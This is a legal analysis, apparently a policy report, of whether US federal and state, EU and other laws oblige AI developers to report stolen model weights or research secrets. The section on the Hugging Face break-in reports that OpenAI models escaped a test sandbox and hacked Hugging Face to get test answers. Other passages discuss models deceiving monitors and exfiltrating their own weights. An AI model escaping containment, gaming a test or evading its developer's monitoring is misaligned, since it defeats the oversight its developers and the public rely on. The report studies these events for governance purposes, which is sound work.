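The SEC may rescind Item 1.05. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, has signaled doubts that the item is useful or necessary, according to Covington's *Preparing for the 2026 Reporting Season in an Evolving Regulatory Landscape* (2025). In the *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind it. They wrote again in April 2026, urging the SEC to rescind the item or narrow it significantly, according to Gharia's *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (2026).

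### Critical infrastructure

The broadest reporting duty in federal law is not yet in force. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide who must report and what counts as a reportable incident. CISA helps defend American networks against hackers.

Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) describes the requirements that the statute already sets. Companies that the rule covers will have to report a covered cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The duty extends across 16 sectors that the government treats as critical infrastructure, such as energy, banking and health care. The 72 hours start when the company reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred, so a company that detects something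 odd has time to investigate.

None of the 16 sectors is devoted to AI, but one is information technology. Under the rule that CISA proposed in 2024, a company in any of the sectors would have to report if it was too large to count as a small business. A smaller company would also have to report if it met a test specific to its sector, such as supplying software to the federal government. OpenAI and Anthropic are far too large to be small businesses, and CISA described the information technology sector broadly, so the proposal would very probably have covered both. A small laboratory with a dangerous model and no government customers could have fallen outside it.

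The final rule may be narrower. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover more than 300,000 organizations, and industry objected strongly. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists the objections, including the number of companies covered, a definition that would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, and overlap with other reporting rules. If CISA drops the size test in response, an AI developer would be covered only if it met one of the sector tests, which could depend on its government customers or on whether other companies rely on its software for critical functions.

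If CIRCIA covers the company, the incidents it must report include a substantial loss of confidentiality in its systems, and the statute does not limit this to personal data. If an intruder copied the weights of a leading model, the company would have a hard time arguing that it need not report, because that is about as serious a loss of confidentiality as an AI company can suffer. Stolen source code would probably count too, if the intruder took a substantial part of it. A case like the OpenAI forum hack is more doubtful, because a company could argue that the loss of some design discussions was not substantial. An employee who remembers a training recipe and takes it to a competitor causes no cyber incident.

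A report to CISA would also avoid most of the problems that trade secret law creates for public announcements. CIRCIA exempts the reports from public records requests and provides that filing one does not waive trade secret protection. CISA could also compare the intrusion with others, although its expertise is in networks rather than AI models.

The statute called for a final rule by October 2025, but CISA was still meeting with industry in June 2026. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, another Wiley alert, reports that CISA has now sent the rule to the White House budget office for review. Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) dates the submission to October 1 and describes the rule's scope as still open. Such reviews usually take up to 90 days but can take longer.

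The CIRCIA rule was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). CISA had meanwhile added fields to its existing incident form so that reports could include the attackers' techniques, using a standard catalog called MITRE ATT&CK. AI companies can already use the form to report a theft of weights, but CIRCIA will not require them to until the rule takes effect.

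### Government contractors

Defense Department contracts have for years required companies to report certain cyber incidents. The standard clause applies to a contractor whose systems hold "covered defense information", which is unclassified but sensitive information connected with a contract, such as technical drawings. A contractor that discovers a cyber incident affecting those systems or that information must report it to the department within 72 hours. It must also preserve images of the affected machines for at least 90 days in case the department wants to examine them.

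In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But a contract does not make all of a company's secrets covered defense information. The weights of a general-purpose model would not normally qualify, because the company trains it for the whole market. A version adapted for the department using sensitive military data might. The department also leaves the clause out of purchases of standard commercial products that it uses unmodified, so an ordinary chatbot subscription would not create a duty to report.

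The location of the secrets also matters, because the clause covers incidents that affect the contractor's system as well as incidents that affect the defense information in it. If a developer keeps its research forum on the same network as its work for the department, an intruder who breaks in and copies only research discussions could still trigger the duty. If the developer follows good security practice and keeps its defense work on a separate network, the same theft would not trigger the duty, so a company can reduce its reporting duties by separating its systems properly.

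The government is extending this approach to other agencies. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026) describes coming rules that would require federal contractors to follow federal security standards and report breaches of "controlled unclassified information" within 72 hours. The term covers sensitive information that the government holds, or that others create or hold on its behalf. More AI companies will probably have reporting duties under these rules, because many civilian agencies buy AI services. But the rules protect the government's information, which does not usually include a company's own weights and research secrets.

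### Deceptive statements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers. Merken and Scarcella write that this power could apply to an AI company that misrepresents the safety of its systems by concealing known security weaknesses, or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. The FTC's power covers almost every commercial company, whether or not it is publicly traded or has government contracts.

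The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, but it does not create a duty to report stolen secrets. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. If a company said that nobody had ever broken into its systems when it knew somebody had stolen its research, the FTC could argue that business customers had relied on the claim. If the company said nothing about break-ins, the FTC would have to argue that this silence made something else misleading. That is difficult if the theft took nothing from customers and did not affect the product they were paying for. The FTC would also have to find out about the theft first, and the Act sets no deadline for the company to report it.

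Lying to the FTC is much riskier than keeping quiet. In 2016 hackers took the data of 57 million Uber riders and drivers while the FTC was investigating an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign an agreement that falsely stated they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of felony. Uber also had notification duties because the stolen data was personal, but a security chief who made similar arrangements after a theft of model weights could face the same charges if an investigation was under way.

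The FTC opened an inquiry into OpenAI in July 2023, a few months after the forum hack. Among other things, it asked about a bug that had exposed some ChatGPT users' payment details that March. The FTC has not published OpenAI's answers, so outsiders do not know whether the hack came up.

When the FTC settles a case over poor security, it often requires the company to report future incidents for many years. Such a settlement could create a reporting duty for an AI company, but the usual wording covers only incidents in which consumers' information is exposed and another law already requires notification. A theft of weights alone would not be covered.

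### Two federal measures on model weights

The federal government adopted two measures that specifically addressed model weights. It abandoned both in 2025, and neither would have worked as a duty to report theft.

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry, to require reports from companies developing models that could pose serious security risks. Until the Commerce Department set a more precise definition, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. The companies had to report their training activities, their safety test results, who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they protected those weights. In September 2024 the department proposed making these reports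 quarterly.

A company could have complied by describing its defenses accurately, even if an intruder later got past them. But the requirement to report who possessed the weights might have obliged the company to disclose a theft, since a thief with a copy arguably possesses them. It would have done so in its next report to the department, perhaps weeks or months later. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department finalized its proposal, so nobody tested that reading.

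The second measure was an export control, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. According to the GAO, the congressional watchdog, companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that the control on weights covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not cover published weights or research secrets.

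Export controls restrict what a company may send abroad. If a hacker had copied a controlled model to a server overseas, the hacker would have exported it without a license, and the developer would not have broken the rule. The rule would have given developers a reason to guard their weights, and exporters who discover that they have broken export rules can get lighter treatment by reporting themselves. But the rule didn't require a developer to report a theft of its model.

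In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirmed that the government had never enforced it. The new rule also removes the export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau still considers theft of AI knowledge a national security problem. The new rule lists "algorithmic theft" among the ways a hostile state could use advanced AI, and the government is responding by restricting access to computing power.

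### The same theft at three companies

Suppose that in December 2026 thieves copy the weights of equally capable models from three American developers and take nothing else. The first developer is a private company that sells only to ordinary businesses. None of the federal laws above requires it to tell anyone. It can call the FBI, sue the thieves if it can find them, or keep the theft to itself.

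The second developer is listed on Nasdaq. If it decides that investors would consider the loss important, it has four business days to disclose it publicly, where the thieves can also see it, unless the Justice Department agrees to a delay. If it decides they would not, it is in the same position as the first company.

The third company is privately held, but it stored the weights on a network that also held covered defense information. It must report to the Defense Department within 72 hours, and the public may never hear about the theft.

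Anyone the thieves later attack is in equal danger in all three cases. Congress, the SEC and the Defense Department wrote these duties to protect infrastructure, investors and military information, and each duty depends on the company's sector, shareholders or contracts. CIRCIA would probably treat the three developers more alike if its final rule keeps the size test, because the trigger would then be the loss of confidentiality. Even then, a company would have to report a stolen model on the same terms as any other substantial loss of confidentiality, regardless of what a thief could do with the model.

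## Do state laws on frontier AI require a report when weights are stolen?

State laws require a report only if the theft leads to somebody's death or injury. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Unlike the federal laws, all three explicitly mention the theft of model weights, but they don't count it as an incident until it has hurt someone. None of them covers stolen source code or research secrets.

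### What counts as an incident

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. The statute, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
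- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

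Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model from a San Francisco company and sell them to a gang, which uses the model to defraud pensioners of $900 million. The company doesn't have to report any of this to the state. The theft itself is not reportable because nobody is physically hurt. The losses don't count as harm from a catastrophic risk because they are below $1 billion and come from thousands of separate frauds.

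If the gang instead uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the theft becomes reportable. But the company knows about the theft and the police know about the death, and they may have no reason to contact each other. The company's reporting deadline starts when it discovers the incident, which it may never do.

SB 53 also has an emergency rule that requires a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of finding that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. If a company learns that thieves are about to use its stolen model in a deadly attack, the rule does not apply unless the theft has already led to a death or injury.

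All four kinds of incident reportable under SB 53 concern a model's weights or its behavior. The law would not have required OpenAI to report the hack of its forum, because the hacker copied design discussions, not weights.

### Three laws compared

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way California's law does. The table compares the three laws, using the amended New York text published by the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315 as enacted in July 2026.

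| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When stolen weights are reportable | If the theft results in death or bodily injury | Same | Same |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
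| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Start date of the reporting duty | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

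New York and Illinois set a shorter deadline, and a company cannot delay it by putting off a firm conclusion. This makes little difference to a theft of weights, however, because the company would have to report only if it had facts supporting a reasonable belief that the theft had caused an injury, not merely that someone had taken the weights.

Every developer that has trained a frontier model or started to train one must report incidents, but the penalties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These laws therefore set no fine for a start-up with a dangerous model and modest sales that fails to report. For a company at the $500 million threshold, a first fine of $1 million would be at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

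The reports can be short. The company must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The states exempt the reports from their public records laws but may pass them on to other authorities, which in California and Illinois include the federal government. Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature a yearly summary that leaves out company names.

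The three laws require only developers to report. If thieves copied a frontier model from a cloud provider's machines, the provider would not have to report the theft, and the developer would have to report it only if it met the injury condition.

### How the trigger became narrower

The injury condition was not in an earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047. That bill would have required a developer to tell the attorney general within 72 hours about any "artificial intelligence safety incident". These incidents included the theft, misappropriation, inadvertent release or escape of a covered model's weights, or unauthorized access to them, if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The company would have had to report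 even if that harm had not occurred. It could still have argued that a particular theft did not raise the risk, perhaps because the thief was a commercial rival, but it would have had to consider the question within three days.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, a transparency bill, in 2025.

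The July 2025 draft of SB 53 had the widest reporting trigger. It defined a critical safety incident to include any unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a foundation model's weights, according to *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July 16 hearing. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data, so this covered all of a large developer's general models, including old and weak ones. A company that knew someone had accessed the weights without permission would have had to report it within 15 days, without having to estimate a risk or trace an injury.

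That trigger was easy to apply but broad enough to annoy companies. Read literally, it covered an employee who opened an obsolete model's files without authorization. Excluding trivial cases might have been better, but the legislature added the injury condition instead.

The change appears in the committee's next analysis, *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on September 11. Staff listed amendments made "to address opposition concerns", including one that limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Others limited the incidents to frontier models, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed independent audits. The industry groups Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. The analysis does not link the harm condition to any particular opponent.

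The analysis also helps resolve an ambiguity in the final text. The words about death or injury follow a list of three events, so a lawyer could argue that they apply only to the last, exfiltration, and that unauthorized access to weights is reportable by itself. A court would probably reject that argument, because the committee understood the amendment as limiting the reporting duty to cases of actual harm.

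A wider definition remains in SB 53's whistleblower chapter, where a theft of weights also counts as a critical safety incident if it results in "damage to, or loss of, property". That definition only helps to decide which employees the chapter protects. If the legislature had also used it for reporting, the $900 million fraud would have made the theft reportable. A company might even have had to report a theft that did no further damage, since losing exclusive control of a trade secret could itself count as a loss of property.

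New York's law changed in a similar way. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature first passed it, required developers to report theft of a frontier model's weights if the theft gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. Developers had 72 hours to tell the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and could be fined up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

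Governor Kathy Hochul objected in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened to replace its entire text with California's or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul then reached a compromise with Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor. She signed the original bill in December 2025, and legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law.

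Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely taken place. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief standard. The compromise works badly for stolen weights, because the deadline now starts with an injury rather than the theft, and the injury may come months later or never. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the legislators' other concessions, including lower penalties and a later start date. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

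Illinois adopted the narrow definition in SB 315, which passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers of frontier models operate across the country. If so, that standard includes the injury condition, although some federal bills would define the incident more broadly.

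New York's regulator might be able to require reports of stolen weights without a new statute. The amended act lets it consider additional reporting requirements by rule if they would promote safety and transparency. Companies would probably object that a rule cannot override the definition the legislature chose, and the act's wording could support either view.

### What companies must say about security

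The same laws require large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. California already requires this, New York will from January 2027, and Illinois will from January 2028. But a company doesn't have to tell anyone that a theft took place.

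A theft could still show up indirectly in these documents. If the company tightened its security afterward and materially changed the framework, it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could redact whatever would endanger its cybersecurity or trade secrets, as long as it described the nature of the redaction and the reason for it. A careful reader might suspect a theft, but the company could truthfully justify the change as a response to growing threats.

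A large developer can also take on a reporting duty that the legislatures did not impose, by promising in its framework to tell the government about any theft of weights. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, and the attorney general can sue if they do not. The promise would be voluntary, because the framework has to explain how the company responds to critical safety incidents, and a theft without injury is not one. The company could also withdraw the promise later by publishing a revised framework.

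All three states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. They also ban large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. A company that knew thieves had a copy of its weights would break the law if it announced that the weights had never left its control, but probably not if it said nothing.

The ban matters most when a company releases a new model. Before or at the release, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and of the steps it took under its framework. If thieves had already copied the model's weights, a summary that relied on the safeguards in the company's own service could mislead readers, because the thieves could run their copy without those safeguards. The company would then have to mention the theft or word the summary very carefully. SB 53 has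 been in force for less than a year, and this reading would be new. The RAISE Act as first passed would have supported this reading better, because it also banned knowing "omissions" in the required documents. The amended act does not mention omissions.

Audits required by Illinois may expose some thefts. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed their frameworks. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and must describe any material deviations. An auditor examining how a company protects its weights would have good reason to ask about intrusions, and would have to report a theft that resulted from ignoring the framework. But if thieves got in even though the company followed its framework, there might be no deviation to describe. The company may also redact the copy of the audit report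 that it publishes and sends to the state.

Whistleblower protections cover more thefts than the reporting duty does. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. An engineer who learned that thieves had taken a model capable of helping with biological weapons could therefore tell the attorney general even if the company had no duty to report the theft.

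These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary network engineer might have to rely on general whistleblower law. The July draft of SB 53 also covered contractors, who often run security systems, but the final act does not. Nor does it protect disclosures to journalists, so it would not have covered the two people who told The New York Times about the forum hack. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

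Large developers in California and Illinois must also let covered employees raise such concerns anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates and share the concerns with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Leopold Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI gave him a warning for taking his security memo to board members. Under these laws, a company would have to share a similar concern about catastrophic risk with its directors through an official process if the researcher's duties made him a covered employee.

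### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident that became public in July 2026 tested the laws' definitions, although it was an attack by AI models rather than a theft of one. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyze whether OpenAI had to report it.

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own. The company had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without instruction from a person.

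Arnold and Llerena conclude that the three state laws arguably did not require a report. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which leaves only the provision on deceptive models. A report under that provision depends on several conditions, each of them open to dispute:

- The models must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They got around its restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to complete the task, and the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
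- The deception must have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment, so this condition is arguably met.
- The episode must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, because most improvements in AI raise the possible consequences of misuse to some extent.

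The case that the last condition was met is somewhat stronger than they allow. The statutory definition of catastrophic risk includes evading the developer's control and carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI's models did both on a small scale. But meeting that condition is not enough without proof of deception, and a company's lawyers could reasonably advise that the evidence was too uncertain to require a report.

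Only California's law was in force that July, so New York's and Illinois's laws could not have required a report, however their definitions are read. OpenAI published its account voluntarily, well within the 15 days California allows for a report. The European Union's rules on serious incidents, covered in the next section, set a different test.

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the laws ask a company to establish facts that a report is supposed to help authorities find out. Nobody can judge whether a model was deceptive, or whether an episode points to greater danger, without details that only the company has. The injury condition has the same problem when weights are stolen, because an authority that knew of the theft could help establish whether the stolen model was used in a later attack.

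Under the provision on deception, a company might have to report that a model had tricked its monitors and copied its own weights to an outside server, even before anyone was hurt. It would not have to report at that stage if a person had copied the same weights there. Yet whoever controlled the server would have the same access to the model in both cases, and a human thief is more likely to intend harm.

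### Models below the threshold

The three laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Companies have been using a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results.

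On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying that many used "considerably less" and reports a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26.

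Anthropic is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold (a frontier model), but it has to report only incidents that involve a frontier model. If thieves stole a Claude model below the threshold and somebody died as a result, Anthropic would not have to report the theft to any of the three states. California and Illinois do encourage companies to report such incidents.

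The September 2025 amendments to SB 53 created this gap. The July draft used the 10^26 figure only to decide which companies were large enough to regulate, and then covered all of their foundation models. The final act also uses the figure to decide which models to cover, so a company can be subject to the act even if its best-selling product is not.

New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if the computing power used to make it cost more than $5 million. The amended act dropped this rule, so a small distilled model is covered only if its own training passes 10^26 operations, even if it can do most of what a frontier model can.

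The timing of a theft can also matter, because companies save copies of a model during training. If thieves took a copy from a run that was planned to pass the computing power threshold but had not yet reached it, the company would already be a frontier developer because it had started the training. But the stolen copy would arguably not be a frontier model, because it had not yet been trained with enough computing power.

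Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because a regulator has to rely on the company's figures for computing power or on estimates, which Kaplan says were often wrong for Claude. California's committee staff foresaw part of the problem in their September 2025 analysis. They attributed progress mostly to using more resources, but warned that more efficient training could reduce the computing power needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm.

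SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department can only advise, because the legislature removed a provision in the July draft that let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the department has no mandate to consider whether a theft should be reportable before it injures someone. Agencies in New York and Illinois must produce annual reports that may recommend any change to the law, with the first due in 2028 in New York and by January 1, 2029 in Illinois.

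## What must be reported in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China?

As of July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since adopted such requirements, but theirs make stolen weights reportable only after somebody is hurt. The EU's AI Act works differently but has nearly the same effect. Ordinary cybersecurity law in the EU and China is broader and can also cover the theft of research secrets.

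### The AI Act's definition

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The EU presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The European Commission says the figure is under review. For now, many Claude models below the American threshold probably fall under the European duty.

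Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes in full, requires these providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

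Article 3(49) defines a serious incident. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, this is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

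A theft of weights does not clearly fit the definition, which concerns an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 3* describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A weights file on a storage server infers nothing until somebody loads it into software that can run it, so copying the file does not make any system malfunction. This objection is not decisive, because Article 55 applies the definition to models, and a court would have to read the word "system" a little more broadly for the duty to work at all.

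The list of outcomes is a bigger obstacle, because copying a file injures nobody and leaves infrastructure running. A lawyer could argue that the theft seriously harms the company's property, since exclusive control of the weights may be worth billions. But the company still has its own copy, and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive deliberately avoids creating exclusive rights in secret information, so such information does not fit easily into the category of property. It would also be strange to read a safety law as requiring a company to report harm that only it has suffered.

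The Act's preamble supports this reading. Under *Recital 115*, providers should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", and a thief who copies a model is neither developing nor using it. The same recital lists "model theft" among the dangers that providers must guard against through adequate cybersecurity. The legislators evidently considered theft, but they treated it as something to prevent and did not add it to the events that a company must report.

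In the European Union, a provider may have to report once the thief uses the model. If a gang used a stolen model to defraud pensioners of $900 million, the fraud would not trigger California's law because the loss is below its $1 billion minimum. The European definition has no such minimum and includes indirect causes, so the provider could well have to report the fraud as serious harm to property, but only if it learned that its model was involved.

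### Five days for exfiltrated weights

Article 55 gives no deadline in days, so the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, bases the deadline for a company's initial report on what its model's involvement led to.

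| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

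The time limit runs from when the company knows, or suspects with "reasonable likelihood", that its model is involved. On a quick reading, the five-day rule seems to require companies to report stolen weights before anyone has been hurt, which the American laws do not.

Whether the Code requires a report of weight theft within five days depends on the words "involvement of their model". They clearly fit a model that copies its own weights to an outside server, or one that an attacker tricks into handing over passwords. They fit badly if a hacker logs in with an employee's stolen password and copies the weights, because the model did nothing to bring that about. The Code also sets its reporting deadlines only for serious incidents, and its glossary provides that the AI Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A signatory could therefore conclude that a theft with no further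 harm is not a serious incident and that the five-day deadline does not apply.

The Code can also reasonably be read to cover theft by outsiders. Its text says "(self-)exfiltration", and the brackets would be pointless if the drafters had meant only models that copy themselves. The recitals also call for an interpretation focused on systemic risk, which rises considerably when a criminal has a capable model. The narrow reading is probably legally sounder, since a voluntary code cannot enlarge the duty in the Act. But a company that has signed the Code would take a risk by relying on that reading, because the AI Office is the first to judge whether the company complied.

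The AI Office could also learn of a theft through a different commitment. Signatories must give the Office a Model Report for each covered model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe this explanation has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include a near miss, which it defines as a serious incident that could have happened but did not. If the explanation relied on filters or account bans that a thief can avoid, losing the weights would undermine it. The company would then have to revise the report within "a reasonable amount of time" and give the Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. California lets companies redact what they publish, but the AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions unless national security laws require them.

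The Code's reporting form suits harm better than theft. An initial report must state the dates, the resulting harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's part in it, and what the company has done or recommends that the authorities do. Unresolved incidents require an update at least every four weeks, and the final report is due within 60 days of resolution. It is unclear when the theft of a model would count as resolved, since nobody can be sure of having found every copy, so the updates could continue for years. The Commission's template of November 4, 2025, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes, uses the same list.

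Research secrets do not appear in the list of deadlines. The Code defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a breach that exposed training code or experimental results could in theory also count as "a serious cybersecurity breach". But the company would again have to connect the breach to its model and to one of the Act's four harms. The 2023 forum hack at OpenAI would have met neither condition.

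### Companies that did not sign

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant here. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list either, but weight theft is not a concern for the many models whose weights they publish.

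Article 55 applies to a company whether or not it has signed the code. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". It could propose its own reporting procedure, and its only deadline would be the Act's "without undue delay", rather than the five days that signatories accept. According to Bertuzzi, signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, which gives companies some reason to accept the stricter timetable.

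The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter intended it for perhaps five to fifteen companies. In a statement published with it, they warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and they wanted the Commission to limit the duties to the most advanced ones. If the Commission does this by raising the threshold, the European rules would no longer cover thefts of somewhat older or smaller models, as is already the case in the United States.

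### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not penalize providers for ignoring Article 55. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and it can now demand documents and propose fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

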